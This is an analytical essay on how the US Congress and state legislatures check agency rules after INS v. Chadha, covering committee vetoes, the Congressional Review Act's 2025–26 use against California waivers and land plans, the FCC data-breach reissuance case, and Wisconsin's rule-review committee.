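Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court applied it to rulemaking in two cases decided together without a written opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). The Court upheld 1982 appeals court decisions striking down a one-chamber veto over natural gas rules and a two-chamber veto over the Federal Trade Commission's rules. The agreement of both chambers did not make a veto constitutional, because Congress still had not presented it to the president. It also did not matter that the Commission was an independent agency. Justice White dissented again, writing that the Court's reasoning had "a particularly hollow ring" when Congress was checking an independent agency.

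In 1987 the Court again removed a veto but kept the rest of the law, this time in a case on airline deregulation. Lower courts have generally done the same since. But also in 1987, an appeals court ruled that the president's power to delay spending had to be struck down along with Congress's veto over the delays.

Congress also tried giving a veto to members supposedly serving as individuals. When it handed Washington's two airports to a new regional authority in 1986, it set up a review board of nine such members who could block the authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1991. Congress then replaced the board's veto with a power to make recommendations that could delay a decision, and an appeals court struck that down too. Congress abolished the board in 1996.

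Congress can still require an agency to report a rule and wait before putting it into effect, which gives members time to pass a law against it. The Court approved of such waiting periods in *Chadha*. An approval requirement might give Congress more control. If the sugar rule had no force until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, either chamber could stop the rule by doing nothing. The REINS Act, a bill that members have repeatedly introduced, would impose this requirement on major rules. It has passed one chamber but never become law. Its defenders point out that every approval would go through both chambers and the president, as Burger required. Its opponents call it a one-chamber veto under another name. The Congressional Research Service suggests that its constitutionality may depend on whether agencies would be sending Congress real proposals or finished rules. Even if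 the courts allowed it, the deportation cases of the late 1940s are a discouraging precedent for requiring approval.

### Committee vetoes after 1983

Joe Biden, then a senator, described Congress's first reaction as "near panic". Congress repealed or amended some vetoes and left others in the statute book, though courts would no longer enforce them. Fisher's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005), written for the Congressional Research Service, reports that Congress had stopped relying on one-chamber and two-chamber vetoes but continued to use committee vetoes. Fisher had counted more than two hundred new vetoes by 1993. A later count reached nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, although it appears to include clauses that Congress repeats every year in its spending laws. A 2026 spending law still requires officials to get approval from the House and Senate appropriations committees before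 levying certain charges.

Agencies most often ask a committee's permission when they want to move money within a budget account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005). Suppose the agency enforcing the sugar rule wants to spend a million dollars of its inspection money on a database. It asks the subcommittees that handle its budget, and one says no. The agency could legally go ahead, since a subcommittee can't bind it. But it has good reason to drop the database, because it needs new money from the same members next year, and they could cut its budget or persuade Congress to fix in law exactly how it spends every dollar.

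Agencies also benefit from the arrangement. According to Fisher, officials still want more discretion than Congress will give them unconditionally, as Hoover did, and committees will allow it if they can object to particular uses. He concludes that White exaggerated the choice facing Congress, because the two branches either used vetoes as before or turned them into informal understandings. *Dead Letter, Live Practice*, a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, agrees that committee vetoes still work, although presidents object to them in statements when they sign the bills. It describes coded language in which a law requires only "notification" of a committee.

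There is better evidence that the clauses survive than that agencies obey them. A count of clauses does not record how often a committee refused approval, or what the agency did next. Much of the evidence also comes from Fisher, who worked for Congress and thought that the Court had relied on a "strained" theory. His explanation is still convincing because it depends on the yearly budget, which agencies can't ignore. But it also suggests that committees will have most influence over how agencies spend money. It gives less reason to think that they kept as much control over rules that bind the public, where an agency may care more about the rule than about displeasing a subcommittee.

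Informal vetoes also fall short of Burger's standard that both chambers deliberate in the open. The House deliberated poorly on Chadha, even for a legislature, but it voted on the floor and left a record. A subcommittee chair who tells an agency to drop a plan may leave no public record.

### What the ruling leaves open

*Chadha* decided who may change the law in the US and by what steps. Burger expressly declined to dispute White's claim that the veto was useful, because a useful procedure can still be unconstitutional. The ruling is therefore little evidence of how well vetoes controlled agencies. It has no bearing on the British and Australian parliaments.

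The facts of the case count against the veto as a form of review. The House reversed a judge's finding about a man's life three days before the deadline, relying on one member's statement and without having the text of the resolution. But the House was reviewing a batch of individual cases, which a large assembly is badly placed to judge. A general rule on used cars or gas prices is closer to the work legislators normally do, and interested companies would make sure members heard about it. White added that the private Acts Congress once passed for immigrants probably got no closer attention.

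A more general argument for Burger's result is that a veto lets one chamber undo a policy that both chambers and a president agreed to. Suppose Congress passes the Food Labels Act to inform buyers about sugar, and ten years later a new House majority vetoes every sugar rule the agency writes. The Act is still law but no longer has any effect, and neither the Senate nor the president has agreed to that. White would reply that everyone had agreed to the risk because the original Act included the veto. That is true, but it is still a large power to leave with a single chamber, especially when its members can use it without explaining what they would accept instead.

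Postell (2026) returns to White's complaint about consistency. The Court has allowed broad delegation by treating agencies' decisions as something other than legislation. If they are not legislation, he argues, Congress should be able to overturn them without passing a law. He concludes that the Court should either enforce real limits on delegation or reverse *Chadha*. This is a strong argument. Burger's best answer is that an agency's rule must stay within a statute and a court can check that it does, whereas the House could veto the suspension of Chadha's deportation for any reason or none. That answer is weaker where the statute is so vague that almost any rule would fit it. It is weaker still in Chadha's own case, because the Court admitted that it knew of no federal court decision reviewing a suspension like his.

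Scholars disagree about how much power Congress lost. Some blame the ruling for the growth of presidential power, while others think informal substitutes for the legislative veto have largely made up the difference. The loss is easier to see for agency rules. In 1982, a majority of both chambers could stop the used-car rule. After *Chadha*, the same majority also needed the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Members had refused to accept that position from Roosevelt, but the Congressional Review Act of 1996 kept the requirement. State courts had to decide whether their own legislatures could keep the legislative veto, and not all of them followed the Supreme Court.

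## The Congressional Review Act: one use in its first twenty years, 22 in 2025

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to pass a law overturning an agency's rule. A disapproval under the Act must become law to take effect, so the president can veto it. Congress used the Act once in its first twenty years, against a workplace rule from the end of Bill Clinton's presidency. In 2025 it used the Act 22 times.

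### From submission to signature

An agency must send a rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, before the rule can take effect. Once Congress has received the rule and the agency has published it, members have sixty calendar days to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval, not counting days when either chamber has formally adjourned. This period and the ones below come from the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional* (2026).

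In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate (the filibuster), but the Act gives resolutions a fast track. If a committee has not acted on a resolution after twenty days, thirty senators can sign a petition to take it out of the committee's hands. For sixty days of Senate session, a simple majority can then call it up and bring it to a final vote. On 2 December 2026, senators agreed by 51 votes to 48 to take up a resolution about pollution from ships in Californian ports, according to the vote-tracking site Incumbent (*Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209*, 2026). The next day they passed the House's version by 51 to 46 (Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026). An ordinary bill with that much support would probably have stalled. Congress could nullify any rule by an ordinary bill, as a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) points out, so the Act mainly adds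 a way past the filibuster.

Each resolution targets one rule and must use the Act's wording, so members who disliked only the type size in the sugar rule would have to strike down the whole rule. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void and the reissue bar applies.

To stop agencies from avoiding review by sending rules just before Congress goes home, the Act restarts the review periods in the next session for any rule that arrives with fewer than sixty working days left in either chamber's session. Congress treats the rule as though it had arrived on the fifteenth working day of the new session. The House's official cut-off in 2024 was 16 August. If the agency sends the sugar rule that November, under President Joe Biden, the rule comes up for review again in early 2025, when Donald Trump is president and his party controls both chambers. Late rules also carry over in the middle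 of a president's term, but the president can then veto any resolution against them.

### Why it takes a change of president

Presidents rarely sign a law against a rule that their own officials wrote. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center counted the resolutions in each two-year Congress and found that only six Congresses passed any between 1996 and 2024.

| Congress | Political situation | Introduced | Passed | Became law | Vetoed |
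|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Bush had just replaced Clinton | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015–16 | Obama faced a Republican Congress | 27 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2017–18 | Trump had just replaced Obama | 77 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 2019–20 | Trump faced a Democratic House | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | Biden had just replaced Trump | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | Biden faced a Republican House | 208 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

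The 20 resolutions that became law in this period and the 22 from 2025 all passed in the first Congress after the White House changed parties. Presidents vetoed the other 17 that Congress passed, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

One of the sixteen disapprovals from 2017–18 was unusual because it overturned a rule issued in Trump's first year in office. The rule came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency, so Trump was not overturning his own cabinet's work when he signed the resolution.

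Members of Congress keep introducing resolutions that have almost no chance of becoming law. In 2023–24 they introduced 208 against 122 different rules, including four against one rule on lending to small businesses. Some even passed the Senate, which Democrats controlled. The GW Regulatory Studies Center plausibly suggests that moderate Democrats facing hard elections could vote against a Biden rule to distance themselves from him, knowing that he would veto the resolution and the rule would survive.

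Even after 2025, Congress has disapproved only a tiny fraction of agency rules. By December 2025 it had disapproved 42 agency actions, and Trump had signed 38 of the resolutions, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). If agencies issued only 3,000 rules a year, a third of the figure Catherine England estimated in 1981, Congress has disapproved about one in 2,100. On that rough assumption, Congress disapproves rules several times as often as the UK Parliament annuls negative instruments, but less often than the Australian Senate disallows instruments.

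### How the calendar changes what agencies do

A better denominator is the set of rules that a hostile Congress could reach. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* examines the rules that Biden's agencies issued after the August 2024 cut-off. More than 100 of them were major rules that the White House had reviewed and that did not result from a court settlement, and Congress disapproved two of these.

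Biden's officials had planned for this by finishing their most important rules in early 2024, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, so that Congress's time for the fast track would run out before Biden left office. For later rules, a White House office weighed the risk of disapproval before approving them. Congress was left mostly with smaller targets, such as a rule about motor vehicles in a single national park. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the analysis, ran that office until Trump took over, so he is praising his own work. His explanation is still persuasive, because even prominent Republicans acknowledged that few consequential rules were available.

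The carry-over also applied to rules whose timing the administration did not choose. Thirteen of the 22 rules that Congress disapproved in 2025 had been submitted normally late in Biden's term. In five of these cases, campaign groups had sued to make the agency issue the rule by a deadline. The agencies issued the rules, but Congress struck them down, and the agencies now face limits on issuing similar ones. The groups might have done better to seek an earlier deadline or wait for another president.

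### Old decisions that agencies never submitted

The other nine disapprovals in 2025 were of decisions that agencies had never treated as rules. The Act covers final rules as defined by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, with exceptions that include rules about particular parties (GW Regulatory Studies Center's *A Lookback at the Law*). Agencies decide which of their actions fit the definition. If an agency doesn't submit an action, the period for objecting doesn't start, so it can't expire.

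Members of Congress who think an agency should have submitted an action for review can ask GAO whether it is a rule. If GAO finds that it is, the Senate's fast-track period starts on the date of the opinion. Congress first used this route successfully after GAO found in 2017 that a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau document was a rule.

In 2025 Republicans asked GAO whether plans for using particular areas of land were rules. The plans came from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land. Between June and September GAO decided that several of them were rules. That December Trump signed resolutions against six of the plans, covering land in Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. The oldest of the six plans dated from 2022. A group of 31 legal scholars had written to congressional leaders that treating the plans as rules contradicted a long-standing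 view of what land plans are.

Congress has also used this method to overturn a mining ban. In January 2023 Biden's interior secretary barred new mining leases for twenty years on about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota, close to a wilderness area. The House voted to disapprove the order in January 2026 by 214 to 208 and the Senate in April by 50 to 49, and Trump signed the resolution on 27 April, according to FOX 9's *Boundary Waters mining ban ends after Trump approves rolled back protections* (2026). By then the order was more than three years old, far outside any ordinary window. The sponsor, Pete Stauber, claimed that no Democratic president could now ban mining there without Congress (Lakeland News' *Trump Signs Resolution Lifting Boundary Waters Mining Ban Into Law* (2026)).

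Agencies may also fail to submit rules by mistake. *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes GAO's April 2026 finding that agencies widely misunderstood the submission and timing requirements or did not comply with them. Agencies often do not know when Congress has "received" a rule, which starts the period for congressional review, because the Act does not define receipt and Congress does not consistently confirm it. GAO recommended that Congress amend the Act to clarify when a rule has been received.

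Until Congress does that, there will be many unsubmitted decisions, some of them many years old. The center therefore advises agencies to send Congress anything that might count as a rule, including guidance documents and land orders. Congress then has a few months to disapprove them, after which it would need an ordinary law to overturn them.

### The California waivers

With the land plans, Congress relied on GAO's opinion that they were rules. With California's emission standards, it went against GAO's opinion.

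Federal law generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but it requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive this ban for California unless the agency finds one of three faults. The EPA has granted more than 50 of these waivers since the 1960s, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026), and seventeen other states follow at least some of California's standards. The agency had always treated a waiver as an order (a decision on one applicant's request) rather than a rule, and GAO agreed in 2023.

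In February 2025 Trump's EPA sent Congress three waivers that the agency had granted under Biden, and it called them rules. One let California in effect ban the sale of new petrol-only cars from 2035. GAO repeated in March that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed in April. The House passed three resolutions to overturn the waivers anyway. On 21 May the Senate decided through a series of procedural votes that the waivers were rules, and it passed the resolutions the next day. Trump signed them on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. That case was still pending in September 2026.

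The majority leader, John Thune, recognised early in 2025 that defying the parliamentarian would weaken the filibuster, but he changed his mind in the spring. If a majority can vote that something is a rule, it can use the fast track against any action it chooses to call one, provided that an agency has submitted the action to Congress or GAO has found that it is a rule.

The EPA did the same on 12 June 2026 with four more waivers, one of them from 2009, covering cars, trucks and lawn-and-garden equipment. In July it added two waivers on pollution from ships and harbour boats.

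### What a court can do about it

The Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Taken literally, this would block lawsuits claiming that an agency had failed to submit a rule or that Congress had acted too late. The EPA argued that the provision also barred California's challenge to the 2026 submissions.

At a hearing in August, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington worried that agencies "could willy-nilly decide what's the final rule, what's an order" (Guillén 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). On 2 September she ordered the EPA to stop relabelling the four waivers and to correct its press release.

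Howell avoided the bar on judicial review by separating two EPA actions. She did not review the agency's submission of the waivers to Congress, which was an action under the Congressional Review Act. But she held that its decision that old orders were now rules was an action under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts can review. The EPA had a weak case on that question because each of the four waiver notices had stated when it was issued that the Congressional Review Act did not apply. She accused the agency of asking the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

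California also had to show an injury that a court order could repair. Howell accepted that she could not stop Congress from voting, so she relied on two injuries smaller than the loss of the waivers. First, a waiver is a kind of licence, and an agency must give its holder a written warning and a chance to put things right before withdrawing it. The EPA had taken away that protection by turning the waivers into rules. Second, California had to spend money on preparing new regulations.

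The Mondaq commentary questions parts of this, including why the court placed the EPA's classification of the waivers under a different statute when the EPA maintained that it had classified them only for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act. This is the weakest point in the ruling. The distinction is still worth having, because without it an agency could call any order a rule and no court could ask whether it was one. The EPA has appealed, arguing that the judge intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg (2026), in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

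The order bound only the EPA. In mid-September the House voted 216 to 211 to disapprove the waiver for ships in port and 214 to 208 to disapprove the one for harbour boats, although Howell extended her order to both waivers that month. James Gallagher, who sponsored the second resolution, said that "a ruling from an activist judge won't stop us" (Random Lengths News' *Congress Aims To Repeal Harbor Clean Air Rules* (2026)). The Senate passed the ship resolution on 3 December, sending it to Trump. The Senate was expected to take up the harbour boat resolution next, and California is likely to sue if Trump signs the ship resolution (LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026)).

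Any such suit would raise a harder question than the one Howell answered. Ann Carlson, an environmental law professor at UCLA, called it "uncharted territory" in the Los Angeles Times' *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge* (2026). If Trump signs, both chambers and the president will have agreed to end the waiver, which is all that *Chadha* requires of a law. California would have to persuade a court that the law is invalid because the Senate passed it with 51 votes under a procedure it should not have used. Courts are usually reluctant to review how a chamber applies its own procedures, so the state may have a better chance with its other arguments, such as the claim in its 2025 suit that the resolutions infringe powers the Constitution reserves to the states.

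### Abuse or restored oversight?

Revesz and his co-author call Congress's use of the Act in 2025 a weaponization. They argue that Congress broke its own law over the waivers, and that its use of the Act against land plans has no logical stopping point before 1996, the year the Act passed. They worry about everyone who has relied on old decisions, including companies that hold oil and gas leases under land plans that agencies never submitted. They also object that the fast track allows little debate and no amendments.

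Larkin (2024) takes the opposing view in *The Return of the Congressional Review Act*, a Heritage Foundation paper. He argues that because agencies must submit their rules to Congress, a rule that was never submitted cannot count as being in effect. On this reading, Congress is recovering a right of review that agencies denied it, and the delay is the agencies' fault. Republican members have similarly defended the waiver votes as the use of an authority Congress already has.

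Each side is partly right, and the two groups of cases deserve different answers. Larkin's argument is strong for the land plans, because a reviewer cannot object to something it has never received, and an agency shouldn't be able to escape review by choosing a different label. But his conclusion would do more damage than the votes Revesz criticises, because every unsubmitted plan would immediately lose its force, along with whatever depends on it. A fixed time limit, such as five years from publication, would protect people who relied on a decision and still give Congress time to find it.

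His argument is much weaker for the waivers. The EPA had not hidden them, and GAO had told Congress twice that they were not rules. Congress could still have overturned them by passing an ordinary law, but the majority lacked the sixty Senate votes it needed to do so.

### After the 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House (Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*). From January 2027 they will be able to pass disapproval resolutions without Republican votes, but Trump can veto them. He told reporters after the election that he has "the power of the veto" (CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like*). To override him, Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives.

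The rules that Trump's agencies finish late in 2026 will come up for review again in the new session, but that will do Democrats little good because Trump can veto their resolutions. The closest precedent is 2015–16, when Republicans controlled both chambers and passed five resolutions, and Barack Obama vetoed all five. Trump might occasionally let one through. *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* (Dorf, 2026) notes that he let a housing bill become law without signing it earlier in the year. He would have less reason to do that for a resolution against his own agencies, unless he had turned against the rule himself.

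The harbour boat resolution has a nearer deadline, because it expires with the current Congress in early January if the Senate has not passed it. The next realistic opportunity after that will probably come in 2029, if a Democrat wins the presidency and the party holds Congress. Democrats in Congress could then use the 2025 precedents to go back and overturn any Trump-era decision that an agency had not submitted. Revesz and his co-author warn of this, and Republicans may come to regret widening the Act.

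The REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve major rules before they take effect, would let Congress block one without the president's help. A Democratic House could then stop a major sugar rule in 2027 by never scheduling a vote, whereas under the Congressional Review Act it would need the Senate's agreement and Trump's signature.

That would give Congress far more power over a president of the other party, but it would also mean far more work under any president. Biden's agencies issued those 100 or more major rules within about five months. Approving each of them would have taken roughly five votes a week in each chamber, even with no breaks for recesses or an election. Most rules would probably have got about as much attention as British MPs give an uncontroversial draft.

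## The ban on reissuing a rule Congress has rejected

When Congress disapproves a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" or issue a new rule that is "substantially the same", unless a later law specifically authorises the reissued or new rule. The Act does not define "substantially the same". By July 2026 only two federal appeals courts had addressed the ban, according to the Federal Communications Commission's court filing *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026).

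Without a ban, an agency could reissue a rejected rule at once, as Australian ministers did in 1931, and Congress would have to pass another resolution and get the president to sign it. In the US, an agency is more likely to try this years later. Disapprovals nearly always follow a change of president, and the new president's officials don't want to bring the rule back. After the presidency changes hands again, their successors might, and the president could then veto any resolution against the revived rule. A six-month bar like Australia's would have expired long before then, but the American ban is permanent, so its scope matters a great deal.

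### Four ways to compare two rules

Suppose an American food agency issues a single order requiring food companies to print the sugar figure, print the salt figure, list allergens and keep records of their recipes. Congress disapproves the order. Five years later, the agency issues a rule on sugar alone. It requires the same figure on the front of the packet, but in type 2 millimetres high instead of 3.

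A court that compared only the wording would allow the new rule, because the wording has changed. But "substantially" can hardly mean that, since an agency could then escape the ban by altering one number. A court that compared the rules' effects on companies would probably block the new one, because a millimetre of type makes little difference to them. If the ban covered the whole subject, it would also block a very different rule, such as one that required sugar figures only on a company's website. A court that compared the new rule with the entire rejected package would allow it, because three of the four parts are missing.

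The Cato Institute's *Should We Fear Zombie Regulations?* cites a joint statement by three senators who sponsored the Act, Harry Reid, Ted Stevens and Don Nickles. They explained that whether a new rule is too similar to a rejected one depends first on how much discretion the underlying statute gives the agency. An agency with wide discretion can write a substantially different rule, but an agency that Congress has told exactly what to do may be able to write only one. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, discusses a case that raises this problem. In 2025 Congress disapproved the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on a charge for waste emissions, a programme that Congress had created in the Inflation Reduction Act. Disapproving a rule does not repeal the statute behind it, so an agency can still have to run a programme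 after being barred from running it in the obvious way.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a brief supporting the FCC that asked the court instead to compare the scope of the two rules, the facts behind them and the agency's reasoning (EPIC 2024). This would heavily favour agencies, because facts nearly always change over several years and an agency can write new reasons whenever it likes, even if the new rule makes companies print the same labels as the old one.

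### The FCC's data-breach rule

In 2007 the FCC began requiring phone companies to tell customers and law enforcement when someone improperly obtained records of a customer's phone use, such as where the calls went. In 2016 it issued a much broader privacy order, aimed mainly at broadband providers. The order set rules on what companies must tell customers about the data they collect, when they need permission to use it and how they must protect it. It also extended the 2007 reporting duty to personal information, such as names and Social Security numbers. Congress disapproved the order in 2017, and the FCC went back to the 2007 rule.

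In December 2023, under President Biden, the FCC voted 3–2 to extend the reporting duty to personal information again. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025) includes a comparison of the three versions, mostly drawn up by the industry's lawyers.

| | 2007 | 2016 (disapproved) | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Records of phone use | Records of phone use and personal information | Records of phone use and personal information |
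| Meaning of personal information | Not covered | Anything linkable to a person or device | Listed items, such as a name with a government ID number |
| Do accidental disclosures count? | No | Yes | Yes, except some made in good faith |
| Who must hear of a breach, besides customers | FBI and Secret Service | FBI, Secret Service and FCC | FBI, Secret Service and FCC |
| Deadline for telling customers | None | 30 days | 30 days |

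Industry groups challenged the new rule in three appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit in Washington, which hears many cases against federal agencies. A random draw sent the first two challenges to the Sixth Circuit, and the D.C. Circuit transferred the third there without ruling on the ban. The dispute over California's waivers, now on appeal in Washington, is about what counts as a rule, not about reissuing one.

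The other appeals court to have addressed the ban is the Ninth Circuit. In 2022 it rejected an argument by Safari Club International, a hunting group, that Congress's disapproval of a broad rule barred a narrower one. It reasoned in part that the two rules were not "substantively identical". If courts required that much similarity, the ban would rarely stop an agency from issuing a new version of a rejected rule.

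### How the judges divided

On 13 August 2025 a Sixth Circuit panel upheld the FCC's rule by two votes to one. All three judges agreed that they could hear the case despite the Congressional Review Act's limit on judicial review, because the FCC had made the rule under its own rulemaking power and not under that Act.

Judge Jane Stranch, writing for the majority, looked at the disapproval resolution to see which rule Congress had rejected, because the ban applies to a rule that loses its force through such a resolution. The 2017 resolution named the whole privacy order, so she compared the new rule with the whole order. She found them very different, since breach reporting was only a small part of the earlier order.

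Stranch added that the rule would survive even if she compared only the two sets of reporting duties. The new duties also applied to relay services, which let deaf people and people with speech disabilities use the phone. They gave companies more freedom over what to tell customers, and they did not treat some good-faith access by a company's own staff as a breach.

Judge Griffin, in dissent, called these differences minor and technical, and the two sets of reporting duties "nearly identical". They are certainly closer to each other than either is to the 2007 rule in what a phone company has to do after a breach. The FCC's best point is probably the new rule's narrower definition of personal information, which Stranch left out of her comparison. A leak of only email addresses could have counted as a breach under the 2016 rule but apparently would not under the new one. Companies would notice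 that change, though most serious breaches would probably fall under both versions.

Griffin disagreed mainly with the whole-package comparison. The Act defines a rule as "the whole or a part" of an agency's statement, so in his view Congress rejected every part of the order when it rejected the order. Stranch accepted that the resolution had cancelled every part, but held that, under the ban on reissuing, a new rule should be compared only with the whole order. That is a fine distinction, since the Act uses the word "rule" for both the cancellation and the ban, and Griffin's reading seems more natural.

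### A rejected package in pieces

Griffin argued that if the majority was right, an agency could respond to Congress's rejection of an order containing rules A, B, C and D by readopting A and B in one order and C and D in another. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Congressional Review Act Bar the FCC's Data Breach Reporting Rule?* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, points out that an agency whose sugar rule Congress had rejected could also put it into a larger order on food labels, which would not be substantially the same as the sugar rule.

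An agency could prepare to get around the ban even before Congress votes. Brendan Carr, one of the two commissioners who voted against the FCC's rule, worried that agencies would protect a rule by packaging it with others in a single document, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026). A larger package would make any later rule less similar to the rejected one, so the ban would be less likely to apply.

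Stranch replied that Congress could prevent this by naming particular rules in its resolutions. Griffin thought the Act did not allow a line-item veto. Even if it does, members would have to guess which parts a future agency might revive, and passing a separate resolution against each one would take up the Senate's time.

In a July 2026 filing, the FCC answered that Congress can disapprove any new rule it dislikes, or take away an agency's power by ordinary legislation. Both points are true, but they don't help much in practice. The FCC published the data-breach rule in February 2024, when Biden could have vetoed a resolution against it. That was six months before the cut-off for review by the next Congress. So unless the FCC was late in sending the rule to Congress, the fast track had closed by the time Donald Trump, who would have been willing to sign a resolution, took office.

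### A field closed for good

The opposite danger is that one quick vote in Congress could permanently bar an agency from regulating a subject. EPIC warned that the industry's reading would create "permanent regulatory gaps". Stranch said that if the ban covers every part of a rejected order, the agency might be unable to reuse even a harmless definition from it. Griffin doubted that a definition alone is a rule, noted that the Act exempts many procedural rules, and said that Congress could always restore an agency's power by passing a law.

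That last reply has the same weakness as the FCC's. The Senate can pass a disapproval with 51 votes, but it would usually need 60 to pass a law restoring the agency's power. The Volokh Conspiracy post, which sides with Griffin, accepts that a disapproval in effect repeals the agency's authority to issue such a rule.

The longest-running example is the first rule Congress disapproved under the Act. In 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard on ergonomics, the design of work to avoid injuries from causes such as heavy lifting and repeated movements. Congress rejected it in 2001, and more than twenty years later OSHA had not replaced it. After the 2025 ruling, the law firm Ogletree Deakins argued that OSHA could lawfully issue a new standard if it differed significantly in scope, structure and requirements.

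A court that compared effects might well agree, since nothing in the Act forbids an agency to regulate the same subject again. It is therefore hard to say how much the ban itself deterred OSHA from issuing a new standard, which would also have faced the political opposition that defeated the old one. But the uncertainty must have had some effect, because an agency has little reason to spend years writing a rule if it can't tell whether a court will treat it as a copy.

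Neither reading solves the more basic problem that a disapproval gives no reasons. The Act fixes the wording of the resolution, so the 2017 one names the privacy order and cancels it in a single sentence. Most of the order concerned broadband, and members may have had no objection to making phone companies report breaches. Griffin's reading would bar the FCC from reissuing that requirement anyway, while Stranch's could allow it even if breach reporting was what members disliked. An Australian senator can avoid some of this confusion by moving to disallow a single provision.

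Griffin's reading still does more to protect Congress's decision to reject everything in the order. It would harm agencies less if courts ignored incidental provisions and asked whether the new rule imposes largely the same duties on the same people. OSHA could then write a different ergonomics standard, but an agency could not bring back a rejected package one piece at a time.

### The rehearing

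The industry groups asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider. By then Carr was chairman of the FCC, and the agency began reviewing the rule in September 2025, which put the case on hold for eight months. The groups suspected that the FCC would repeal the rule but still wanted a new ruling, because the panel's reading would remain as a precedent. They told the court that agencies could use that reading to get around all sixteen disapprovals that Congress had passed since January 2025. This was exaggerated, because an agency can't split a rule that has only one part, though it could include such a rule in something larger.

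The FCC opposed a rehearing. Carr had said in 2023 that the rule "plainly violates the law", but his agency told the court that the industry's worries were exaggerated. Both sides accepted that an agency may not simply readopt a rejected rule, and the FCC described their disagreement as one of degree.

On 31 July 2026 a majority of the Sixth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case. The order, *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC* (2026), vacated the panel's decision, so the whole-package reading is no longer binding even in that court. The order also weakens Ogletree Deakins's advice about ergonomics.

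The industry groups filed their brief on 1 September, according to Neenan's *Telecom Industry Groups to Sixth Circuit* (2026). They argued that both versions of the rule require companies to notify customers of the same kind of breach, by the same deadline and with the same basic message. A week later, a legal advocacy group supported them in its own brief, WLF's *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC* (2026), arguing that the panel's decision had stripped the Act of practical effect. The full court heard the case in the third week of October, and the judges asked both sides tough questions, according to Neenan's *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (2026). They had not announced a decision when that report appeared on 27 October.

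The judges may not settle what "substantially the same" means. The industry also argues that the FCC never had the power to regulate breaches of personal information, and Griffin agreed. If most of his colleagues also agree, they can strike down the rule on that ground alone, and agencies would still not know how different a second rule must be from the rejected one.

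## US state rule-review committees and the courts

Many US states also let legislators review agencies' rules, and some have given a small standing committee the power to stop a rule without a vote in either chamber. Because the same few members see every rule, nobody has to spot a bad one and then find time to debate it, as British MPs must. Wisconsin's committee kept one rule out of force for most of four years and blocked another indefinitely. In July 2025 the state's Supreme Court struck down these powers, and the governor and legislators then fought over whether other committees could still delay a rule.

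### Wisconsin's ten-member committee

Suppose a Wisconsin agency wants to issue the sugar rule. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025), the agency first needs the governor's approval for a statement of the rule's scope. It then estimates the economic impact, sends the text to the Legislature's staff for review, holds a public hearing and gets the governor's signature. Next, the relevant committees in each chamber have up to 60 days to review the rule. Until 2025, it then went to the Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules, which could stop it.

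The Legislature created the joint committee in 1966 with much weaker powers. After a complaint and a public hearing, six of its nine members could suspend a rule already in force, but they then had to introduce a bill to repeal it. If the bill failed, the committee could not suspend the rule again. If it passed, the agency needed a new law before it could reissue the rule. In 1979 the Legislature let the committee object to rules before they took effect.

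Legislators removed the main limits on the committee in the 2017–18 session. A 2017 Act let it object to a new rule indefinitely, and only a new law could lift the objection. In late 2018, shortly before Tony Evers, a Democrat, replaced a Republican governor, Republicans also let the committee suspend the same rule any number of times. Schultz (2025), in *Evers, Republicans and the fight over state government power*, dates the indefinite objection to the 2018 session too, but the court traces it to the 2017 Act.

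| Power | Applied to | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | Rules not yet in force | 30 days, or 60 if the committee chose; longer between sessions |
| Objection | Rules not yet in force | The end of the session, unless a bill against the rule had become law |
| Indefinite objection | Rules not yet in force | Only a law authorising the rule |
| Suspension | Rules in force | The end of the session, unless a bill against the rule had become law |
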